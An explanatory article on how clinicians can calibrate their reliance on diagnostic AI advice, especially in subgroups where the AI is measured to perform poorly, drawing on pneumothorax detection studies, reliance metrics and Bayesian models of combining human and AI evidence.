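# How clinicians should weigh AI advice where the AI is known to be weak

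## Trust, reliance and known weaknesses: the basic ideas

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag findings on scans, estimate patients' risks and suggest treatments. Usually the software supplies a prediction and a clinician makes the decision, so she must judge how much the prediction should change her own view. No fixed rule can settle this, because the same software may be excellent on one group of patients and poor on another.

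A radiologist is reading the chest film of a ventilated patient in intensive care. The patient cannot sit up, so the radiographer took the film with him lying on his back. At the base of the right lung, the angle between the ribs and diaphragm looks deeper and darker than it should, which can be a sign of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The hospital's AI highlights any region it rates as suspicious, and it has highlighted nothing on this film. The software does well across the hospital's films overall, but when a patient is lying flat and the trapped air is low in the chest, it misses more cases than it finds.

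Such a group of cases is a known weak area, meaning that people can describe the group and have measured the AI doing worse on it than it does on average. A hospital with this measurement could give the radiologist a behaviour description, a short statement of how the AI performs on that group. The hospital would hope for differential attention, meaning that she checks the AI's advice more closely on those cases than on others. Or the hospital could use selective prediction, a design in which the software withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong.

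With a blank screen, she also can't tell why she and the software disagree. The software may have missed the deep angle, which would be an attention difference, where one of them detected a sign that the other missed. Or it may have detected the angle but given it little weight, which would be a comprehension difference. An interpretable AI would let her tell the two apart by showing which signs it found and how it weighed them.

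### Trust and reliance

The radiologist's trust in the AI is her belief about how reliable it is. Researchers measure this attitude by asking her about it. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which her decisions follow the AI's advice, so researchers measure it from those decisions. Trust and reliance often don't match. She may think well of the software but overrule it because she remembers last week's CT. A colleague at the end of a night shift may doubt the software but sign off its reading because thirty films are waiting.

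The distinction comes from research on older machines. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts studies from the 1980s in which users of computerised decision aids accepted plainly wrong advice. Accident investigators, meanwhile, met operators who had ignored systems they should have heeded. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described these two failures under the names still used for them, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause it, often because the designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is.

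In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See connected those failures to trust. They described cases of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See placed trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to rely on it. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence can still keep a person who trusts a machine from relying on it.

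Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. But trust can match a machine's overall record and still be wrong for a particular case, so they added functional specificity, the degree to which trust tracks particular functions and modes of a system instead of the system as a whole. For a radiologist, the distinctions that matter are mostly between kinds of patient and kinds of finding. For her, calibrating trust means matching it, and the reliance that follows, to the AI's accuracy on the kind of case in front of her.

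Clinical studies still measure trust in AI mostly by questionnaire. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those used self-report. A doctor's report that her trust rose after a training session doesn't show whether she then followed the AI's advice for the right patients. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that people may report high trust in a system simply because its answers match their own.

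### How an average hides a weak area

Two figures usually describe a diagnostic AI: sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it finds, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it leaves alone. Both are averages, and an average puts only a loose limit on how bad one group can be. Suppose a group makes up a share *x* of the cases and the AI's overall sensitivity is *S*. The worst possibility is that every miss falls inside the group, which gives

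$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied this to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product for chest films whose published sensitivities averaged 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so sensitivity in women could be as low as 66% with the same overall figure. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. (Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of the diseased patients, since only they enter into sensitivity.) These are lower bounds, not evidence that the product does worse in any group. Readers can seldom find out whether it does, because only 77 of the 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI that Walston and colleagues examined gave both results and patient numbers for any group by sex, age or ethnicity. Newer studies were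 not significantly more likely to give results by group.

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied a situation much like the radiologist's in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. They tested CXR-AID, a commercial Fujifilm product, on University of Tokyo Hospital films of patients lying on their backs. They counted each side of the chest separately, 114 with a pneumothorax and 340 without, and used CT as the reference. Specificity was 94.3% and sensitivity was 61.0%. Sensitivity was 97.4% for large pneumothoraces (deeper than 35 mm on CT) and 44.9% for smaller ones. It was 69.5% in the upper lung zone and 37.5% in the lower zone.

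So a blank screen is decent evidence against a large pneumothorax, the kind that usually needs a drain, but weak evidence against air at the base of the lung (Bayes' rule can be used to work out how weak). A doctor who knew only the 61% figure would trust the software too little about large pneumothoraces and too much about air at the base. The data come from one hospital, and the interval around the lower-zone figure runs from 27% to 49%, but even its upper end is well below the lower end of the upper-zone interval.

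### Where weak areas come from

The most familiar source of weakness is rarity. A model trained on few examples of a condition learns it badly, and because the condition is rare, the failures have little effect on average performance. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist sort the test cases of a hip-fracture model into subtypes. Overall sensitivity was 98.1%, but it was 91.1% for cervical fractures (13% of the total) and 90.0% for subtle fractures (6% of the total). The model missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures, which has little effect on sensitivity across the full set of 643.

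The subtle fractures also illustrate a second source, findings that are hard to tell from something else. Ten of the software's 19 false alarms in the Tokyo study were skin folds, whose edge on a film resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. Four more were bullous emphysema, air-filled spaces inside the lung.

Poor labels do damage of another kind. In a large public set of limb and joint films, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report, only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease carried the label "abnormal", presumably because radiologists often do not bother to mention it. A model trained on those labels separated such cases from normal ones with an AUC of 0.76, against 0.91 for abnormalities in general. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance.)

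A model can also learn the wrong sign. In a widely used chest-film collection, 80% of the test films with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. The model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. It was therefore weaker on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) found the same weakness in CheXNet, a well-known research model, on different patients. The Tokyo data show no sign of it in CXR-AID, since drains were about as common among the pneumothoraces it found (45%) as among those it missed (42%). Weak areas are specific to each product, so a hospital cannot rely on a list made for another one.

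Equipment and technique also affect how well an AI performs. When the patient's body was rotated on the film, the odds that CXR-AID would find a pneumothorax fell to about a sixth. Hospital records rarely hold such details. The usual audit splits cases by recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method misses failures that stem from how a machine acquired the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about technical, anatomical and demographic groups whose defining data are missing. AI tools therefore presumably have many weaknesses that no one has identified.

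Some audits look for weak areas and find no notable ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader across groups by age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density. But the groups can be too small to support firm conclusions. In a related study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 25 of 29 groups had fewer than 300 cancers.

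Clinicians also have weak areas, often different from the AI's. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026), which covered 353 lung nodules and masses in 102 patients, two radiologists had trouble with ground-glass nodules, which look like faint hazy spots, while two commercial AIs had trouble with central nodules, large masses and patients with many nodules. The radiologists were better overall, but a radiologist who always ignored the software would lose its help on the nodules she finds hardest.

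### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or reject it. An invented example shows how researchers turn these four outcomes into rates. A radiologist reads 200 films for pneumothorax, answers yes or no for each, then sees the AI's answer and gives a final one. At first the two agree on 160 films and are both right on 150 of those. They disagree on the other 40, and since the question is yes or no, one of them must be right each time. The AI is right on 25 of these films and the radiologist on 15. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 25 films where it is right and on 3 of the 15 where it is wrong, and she changes nothing where they agreed.

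| AI's advice and her final answer | All 200 films | The 40 initial disagreements | Name, where they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | 165 | 15 | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right, rejected | 10 | 10 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong, followed | 13 | 3 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong, rejected | 12 | 12 | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. She had 15 chances to do that and did it 3 times, a rate of 20%. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. She did that in 10 of 25 cases, or 40%. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the two measures of appropriate reliance that *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced: relative self-reliance, here 80%, and relative AI reliance, here 60%. Both are needed because a doctor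 who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance but zero on relative self-reliance, and a doctor who always ignores it scores the reverse.

An older convention counts all 200 films, regardless of her first answer. By that measure, she followed wrong advice on 13 of 25 films, an over-reliance rate of 52%, and rejected right advice on 10 of 175, an under-reliance rate of 6%. She had already made ten of those 13 errors before she saw the AI's answer, so the older convention counts them as over-reliance even though the AI did not change her mind. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of 22 experiments used the older convention and ten used Schemmer's, so percentages from different studies often cannot be compared.

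Simpler measures of reliance are more misleading. The radiologist's final answers match the AI's on 178 films, or 89%, but this overstates her reliance because she reached 160 of those answers without advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual remedy, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's. She switched on 18 of the 40 films where they disagreed, but this figure doesn't account for whether switching was wise. Agreement between her and the AI also proves less than it seems to, since they read the same image and she already has much of the AI's evidence, and on ten films they agreed on the wrong answer.

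With the AI's advice, she is right on 88.5% of the films, compared with 82.5% on her own and 87.5% for the AI alone. This is called complementarity, because the two together are more accurate than either alone, though here they are only one percentage point more accurate than the AI. If she had picked the right side of every disagreement, she would have reached 95%.

The rates measure how people behave but not why. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) associates with time pressure and high workload. But a radiologist may also check the output carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. The rates also do not transfer easily from the laboratory to the ward, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd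 workers. Fewer experiments have studied how clinicians respond to AI errors.

### Decisions that are neither yes nor no

Everything in the table assumes that the clinician is answering the same question as the AI and either accepts or rejects its answer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that clinical work often doesn't fit this assumption. The radiologist with the blank screen might write "possible small pneumothorax at the right base, suggest CT". It is hard to say whether that follows the AI or rejects it, and an experiment that made her tick "present" or "absent" would leave out the CT suggestion, which mattered most to the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues make this criticism of well-known studies in which wrong AI diagnoses misled doctors. In practice, they argue, the wrong advice might still have prompted a test or an early follow-up.

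They also point out that clinicians adopt parts of a recommendation and leave the rest. Experiments, they say, show the AI's answer at a fixed moment, often after a first reading, whereas on a ward the same prediction may come as a bedside alert or after the doctor has placed the order. They add that software may be useful for purposes nobody scored, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

This position paper argues from its authors' earlier studies and other published work, without new measurements. Part of its case is old, since Lee and See had already conceded that reliance comes in degrees and said they treated it as all-or-nothing for convenience. The point about tests and follow-up is harder to dismiss, because it means a vignette experiment can overstate the harm bad advice would do to a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep the measures but ask for more realistic settings,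 such as having radiologists write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient.

In known weak areas, measuring whether doctors accept or reject AI advice is still useful because it can show what questionnaires and accuracy figures can't. If a CT can settle the question and the doctor recorded her own reading first, a researcher can compute over-reliance separately inside and outside the weak area and see whether she resists wrong advice more often where the AI is poor. Accuracy alone would not show this. In the Tokyo study, six intensive-care doctors read films before and after seeing the software's output, and the residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. That is a real net gain, but it doesn't show whether some residents crossed out a correct finding because the software marked nothing.

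## How much weight the AI's advice deserves in a given case

Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, whatever kind of patient she sees. Her AI is right in 90% of ordinary cases but only 60% of cases in a known weak area, which accounts for 20% of her patients. The AI's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

If she always follows the AI, she is right 84% of the time, compared with 80% on her own. If she follows it in ordinary cases and keeps her own answer in the weak area, she is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% of the time. To gain those four points, she only has to recognise which patients belong to the weak area, not judge each piece of advice.

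Her choice matters only when she and the AI disagree. We can assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the cases she gets wrong are no harder than usual for the AI. In ordinary cases, the AI is right and she is wrong 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time. The AI is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. In the weak area, the two figures are 12% and 32%, so the AI is right in only 27% of disagreements.

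| Per 1,000 patients | Ordinary cases (800) | Weak area (200) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 208 | 88 | 296 |
| AI right | 144 (69%) | 24 (27%) | 168 (57%) |
| Clinician right | 64 (31%) | 64 (73%) | 128 (43%) |

A clinician who knew only the last column would always side with the AI. In the weak area, she would gain 24 correct answers but lose 64.

The clinician's errors and the AI's are seldom independent, because a blurred film is hard for both. This changes how often the AI is right when they disagree, but not whose answer she should follow. On a yes-or-no question, the share of cases where only the AI is right minus the share where only she is right always equals the gap between their accuracies. If she also made every error the AI made in ordinary cases, they would disagree in only 10% of those cases, and the AI would be right every time. If they never erred on the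 same case, the AI would be right in 67% of ordinary disagreements. In the weak area, the AI would be right in 0% of disagreements if their errors overlapped as much as possible and 33% if they never overlapped. Whatever the overlap, she should follow the AI in ordinary cases and not in the weak area.

Even under this policy, the clinician gave way in 64 of the 128 disagreements in which she was right, so her over-reliance rate would be 50% by Schemmer's measure. If she knows only which group a patient belongs to, she can't lower that rate without losing accuracy.

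### Her confidence in the single case

Usually she knows more than that, because some films leave her in no doubt and others leave her guessing. Say that she is 95% sure in half her cases and 65% sure in the other half, and that she is right exactly that often, which keeps her average at 80%. Let *c* be her confidence in this case and *a* the AI's accuracy on this kind of case. If their errors are independent at each level of confidence, then when they disagree

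$$\text{odds that the AI is right} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{c/(1-c)}$$

| Her confidence | AI right, ordinary disagreement | AI right, weak-area disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32% | 7% |
| 65% | 83% | 45% |

The clinician should follow whichever is more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's. When she is sure, she should overrule the AI even in ordinary cases, where it is normally more accurate than she is. When she is unsure, she should defer to it in ordinary cases. If she is unsure in the area where the AI is weak, choosing between the two is close to a coin toss, and a CT or a second reader would help her more. Following this rule raises her accuracy from 88% to 90%.

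The rule depends heavily on its assumptions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for combining two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no can be less accurate than the worse party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. Calibrated means that a condition is present in 70% of the cases to which a party gives a 70% probability. The result applies both to averaging the probabilities and to following the more confident party.

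Following whichever party is more confident can give worse results than following either one alone, as an invented set of 300 films shows. On the first 100 films, the radiologist is 95% sure and gets 95 right, while the AI is 70% sure and gets all 100 right. On the second 100, they swap roles. On the last 100, both are 70% sure, give the same answers and get 40 right. Each is perfectly calibrated over the whole set (95 out of 100 right at 95%, 140 out of 200 at 70%), and each gets 235 films right alone. Following the more confident one gets 230 right. The radiologist's 95% is accurate across all the films on which she feels that sure, but she is wrong on all five of those where the AI disagrees.

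The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often such cases arise. Its one exception is that deferring to a party who is both certain and calibrated is always safe, so one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues conclude that any other guarantee needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. A hospital that wants to tell its radiologists when to defer to the AI should therefore record their first readings as well as the AI's output, and count who was right when they differed. The theorem doesn't apply to the 88% policy, because that policy uses a measurement of who does better on which group.

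### Weakness has a direction

So far we have treated accuracy as one number, but a diagnostic AI can miss disease, raise false alarms or do both. Bayes' rule accounts for the two kinds of error separately. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

If an AI has a sensitivity of 0.60 in a weak area and a specificity of 0.95, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. A patient whose chance of disease was 20% (odds of 0.25) has a 75% chance after a positive result and a 9.5% chance after a negative one. The table compares this AI with one that has no weakness and one that has the opposite weakness.

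| Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of disease after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 83% | 1.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 75% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 37% | 2.0% |

Poor sensitivity barely affects how far a positive result can be trusted, but it makes a negative result far less reassuring, since disease is then seven times as likely after one. If the AI instead raises many false alarms, as software might on films with skin folds, its positives are suspect but its negatives are still useful. A warning that the AI is weak is therefore incomplete unless it says which kind of error the AI tends to make. When the problem is poor sensitivity, a clinician who discounts everything the AI reports will disregard good positives along with poor negatives.

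The radiologist with the blank screen can now estimate how much the blank should lower her suspicion. In the Tokyo study, the software detected 37.5% of lower-zone pneumothoraces, with a specificity of 94.3% (measured for each whole side of the chest, so it only approximates the specificity for one zone). If she put the chance of a pneumothorax at the base at 20% before looking at the screen, the blank lowers it to about 14%. A mark would have raised it to about 62%. For a large pneumothorax, where sensitivity was 97.4%, a blank would lower the same 20% to 0.7%. Whether 14% justifies a CT depends on what a missed pneumothorax could do to this patient and on the risk of moving him to the scanner.

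### Evidence that both already have

These sums hold only if the AI's result adds information that the 20% didn't already reflect. The radiologist reached her 20% by looking at the same film. If the software marked the deep angle that had already worried her, multiplying her odds by the full factor would count that angle twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who counts key test results twice because she doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes them into account. They distinguish an AI's value alone from its marginal value, meaning how much it can improve the decision of someone who already has her own information. An AI that repeats what the clinician knows has almost no marginal value, however accurate it is. They prove that the ratio between the two values can be anything from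 zero upwards.

At the other extreme, they describe a rare disease that doctors treat only above some threshold of probability. Suppose 1% of patients have it, the threshold is 50%, and the clinician's findings and the AI's result each multiply the odds by 12. Either one alone raises the probability of disease to 11%, which is too low to treat. If the two rest on separate evidence, together they raise it to 59%, and the clinician treats.

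*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a model that gives the correct weights. The model measures evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplying odds into adding. Evidence for disease is positive and evidence against it is negative. The clinician's evidence is $\ell_H$ and the AI's is $\ell_A$. Each is a sum over cues, which are small independent pieces of evidence. Some cues belong only to the clinician, some only to the AI and some to both. The overlap *s* is the share of the AI's cues that the clinician already has.

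Each party also has a capability, $\tau_H$ or $\tau_A$, which measures how informative its cues are in total. A party with capability $\tau$ working alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The clinician who is right 80% of the time has a capability of 1.42. Her AI has a capability of 3.28 in ordinary cases and 0.13 in the weak area.

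Two further numbers describe how she combines the evidence. Awareness, $\alpha$, is the fraction of the true overlap that she allows for, from 0 (she treats the AI as a wholly independent source) to 1. The other, $\beta$, multiplies the weight she gives the AI, and 1 means no discount. Kong and colleagues call $\beta$ trust, but they infer it from decisions, so it is closer to reliance. She answers yes when $w_H\ell_H + w_A\ell_A$ is above zero, with the weights

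$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H - \tau_A\,\alpha s}{\tau_H - \tau_A\,\alpha^2 s^2}, \qquad w_A = \beta\,\frac{\tau_H\,(1-\alpha s)}{\tau_H - \tau_A\,\alpha^2 s^2}$$

The ideal user has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. If she and the AI are equally capable, both weights become 1/(1 + *s*). Suppose each party's evidence favours disease by 3 to 1, starting from even odds. If their evidence doesn't overlap, the correct combined odds are 9 to 1, a 90% probability of disease. If she already has half the AI's evidence, both weights are two-thirds and the probability is 81%. If she already has all of it, the probability is 75%, the same as before she saw the AI's output.

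A clinician with $\alpha = 0$ would say 90% in all three situations. Economists call this correlation neglect. When she and the AI are equally capable, it makes her overconfident but doesn't change her yes-or-no answer, since the correct weights shrink by the same proportion. Overconfidence can still do harm, for instance if it leads her to cancel a CT. When they are not equally capable, correlation neglect also changes her answer. In the weak area, with an overlap of 0.9, the AI's evidence deserves about a ninth of the weight of hers, but a clinician who neglects the overlap weights them equally.

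### When the pair does worse than one of them

An ideal user never loses by seeing the AI's output, because she can give it a weight of zero. The pair is then at least as accurate as either party alone. Any loss must come from how she combines the evidence, and for a user who ignores overlap entirely, Kong and colleagues derive exactly where it occurs. Seeing the AI's output makes her less accurate than she was alone when

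$$\tau_A < \frac{\beta + 2s - 2}{\beta}\,\tau_H$$

This can happen only if *s* is above 1 − $\beta$/2. A second threshold marks the capability above which the AI alone beats the pair:

$$\tau_A > \frac{2\beta - 1 + \sqrt{(2\beta-1)^2 + 8\beta s}}{4\beta s}\,\tau_H$$

Put into accuracies for the 80% clinician, with $\beta = 1$, the two thresholds give these ranges.

| Overlap *s* | AI accuracy at which she does best alone | At which the pair does best | At which the AI does best alone |
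|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | up to 90% | above 90% |
| 0.7 | below 70% | 70% to 83% | above 83% |
| 0.9 | below 77% | 77% to 81% | above 81% |

The range of complementarity shrinks from both ends as the overlap grows. A hospital can't count on a more powerful model to reduce the overlap. If an AI grows by adding cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap stays at the share of the pool that the clinician already has. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which could make the clinician and AI more accurate together even if the AI's own accuracy didn't improve.

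Inside the harmful range, a more accurate AI can lower the clinician's accuracy further. With an overlap of 0.9, an AI that is right 60% of the time lowers her accuracy from 80% to 79.4%, and one that is right 67% of the time lowers it to 79.0%. The more accurate AI has more evidence, so its log-odds are larger, but she already has nine-tenths of that evidence. When her own cues mislead her, the AI repeats them and pushes her further in the wrong direction, and the new tenth is too little to make up for it. The new evidence outweighs the repetition only when the AI's accuracy passes 77%.

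But the harm in this example is about one percentage point. The model understates the danger because it assumes the AI's stated probability is well calibrated, so that a weak AI reports something near 50% and has little influence. In a known weak area, the software may well report 90% on cases where it is right 60% of the time. Its log-odds would then be 2.2 when they should be 0.4, and the clinician should give its evidence less than a fifth of its face value, even before allowing for overlap. If she deferred to it on those cases, her accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. In a known weak area, this overconfidence is a bigger danger than double-counting.

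Giving the AI less weight than it deserves can partly protect a user who double-counts. At an overlap of 0.9, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 means the AI stops harming a clinician who is 80% accurate once its own accuracy reaches 74%, instead of 77%. But the reduction can also make the pair less useful. At an overlap of 0.3, the AI alone overtakes the pair once it is 87% accurate, instead of 90%. The best value of $\beta$ therefore depends on the AI, the user and the kind of case, and it isn't always 1.

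These thresholds assume that a patient is as likely to have the disease as not before anyone looks at the evidence, which is rare in medicine. Kong and colleagues show that when the odds are uneven, the ranges in which one party does best alone only widen for a user who ignores overlap. The model also reduces each party's evidence to a single sum, so it can't distinguish a difference in attention from a difference in comprehension.

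### How much weight lay people gave a chatbot

Kong and colleagues estimated their model from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part Kong and colleagues used, workers answered alone, stated their confidence, talked to a chatbot and answered again. Some used GPT-4o and others the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. After dropping conversations in which the chatbot never settled on an answer, Kong and colleagues had 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

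The chatbots raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, lower than the 88.4% the model scored alone on the same questions. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight that an ideal user would have given it.

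That figure calls for caution because it depends partly on how Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence. They used its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at the same question, which the workers never saw. On 62% of the observations the model was right every time or wrong every time, and the researchers set those cases at 99.5% certainty either way. Changing that setting moved $\beta$ between 0.22 and 0.37. The low weight may therefore partly reflect what the workers could not know about the AI, and need not mean they distrusted it. The workers may also have been overconfident in their own information. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to such overconfidence than to doubts about the AI.

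The data are less clear on double-counting. The preferred estimates of overlap are small, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with about 0.20 in mathematics and none in moral reasoning. A second method reverses the order of the models, giving 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. The two methods also give different estimates of $\alpha$, 0.3 and 1. Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect of overlap but can't establish how much of it workers allowed for. A clinician and an AI that read the same film probably share more evidence than a worker and a chatbot do, so double-counting could matter more in radiology. In 2023, economists found that radiologists both underweighted AI predictions and ignored this overlap in evidence, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*.

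Kong and colleagues then estimated how much accuracy would have improved with better calibration. When a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, they used a statistical rule to replace her final answer with whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given her stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%.

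With Llama, the paper's abstract puts the rule's benefit at "almost nothing", and the detailed results show a loss of 1.4 points. The rule took account of how often Llama was right, but the workers had read its answer to the question at hand and could notice when its reasoning was bad. Noticing this helps little when the AI is nearly always right, but with this weaker AI it helped more than knowing the track record. A clinician working where the AI is weak may be in a similar position if she can inspect the region it marked, but if it marked nothing, she has nothing to inspect. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates, which come from lay people answering exam questions, may not carry over to medicine.

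### The right amount of reliance on the wrong cases

A clinician can follow the AI as often as she should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate errors in how often a person follows the AI from errors in which cases she follows it. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI, and they compare her with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers. Reliance loss is what she loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if she picks the best cases for it. Discrimination loss is the rest of the gap between her and the ideal, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

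The clinician from the start of this section illustrates both kinds of loss. Her best policy was to follow the AI only in the 208 of 296 disagreements (70%) that were ordinary cases, which made her right on 880 of 1,000 patients. If she follows the AI in every disagreement, she is right on 840, and the 40 lost are all reliance loss. If she follows it in 70% of disagreements but doesn't distinguish ordinary cases from the weak area, she is right on about 828, which is worse than the AI alone. This loss is all discrimination loss, because her reliance rate matches that of the best policy. Training her to trust the AI more in all cases, or less in all cases, would not fix it.

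Guo and colleagues applied the split to three earlier experiments, all with lay people. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), online workers answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people told the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to people shown a heatmap of the words it used, but a smaller discrimination loss.

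The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the main analysis scores the ideal decision-maker on the same cases it learned from, which inflates its score. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a stricter method.

Giving the AI the same weight every time is one habit that would produce this kind of loss. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call it naïve advice weighting. A person averages her own estimate and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not she knows something the algorithm doesn't. A radiologist with this habit would give the AI's estimate as much weight when she remembered last week's CT as when she had only the film, so she would follow it too closely in the first case and not closely enough in the second.

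In the first experiment, online participants used an algorithm's forecasts to help predict demand for 20 products. They tended to give the forecasts a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which information the algorithm had used, and their error fell by 25%. A third encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's forecast instead of averaging, and to adjust it only for information of their own. Their error fell by 34%.

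## How clinicians respond to AI errors without a warning

The clinician who followed her AI in ordinary cases but kept her own answer in its weak area was right 88% of the time. To do that, she had to know about the weak area. Often nobody has measured it or told her about it, so she must discover it herself. She might notice that the AI's answers don't fit one type of patient, or learn over time from those patients' outcomes. In experiments, clinicians have mostly failed to do either.

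### An AI that was wrong about one kind of patient

The closest test is a randomised experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. Two cases came without AI, six with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and one with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

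In three of the six AI cases, the scores came from an ordinary model. In the other three, the researchers used a rule to bias the scores. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists three such rules, and each clinician met only one of them. The first gave a high heart-failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. The second gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over, and the third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. The scores for the other two diagnoses stayed ordinary. A behaviour description could specify a group such as "patients aged 80 or over" in a few words, but the clinicians did not know that any of the scores were biased.

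Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The ordinary AI raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased AI lowered it by 11.3. Most of the loss was in specificity, as expected from rules that raise false alarms. Accuracy probably fell further on the diagnosis with the biased score, because the study's registration defines accuracy over all three diagnoses and only one of the three scores was biased. If the whole loss fell on that diagnosis, accuracy on it dropped by about 34 percentage points.

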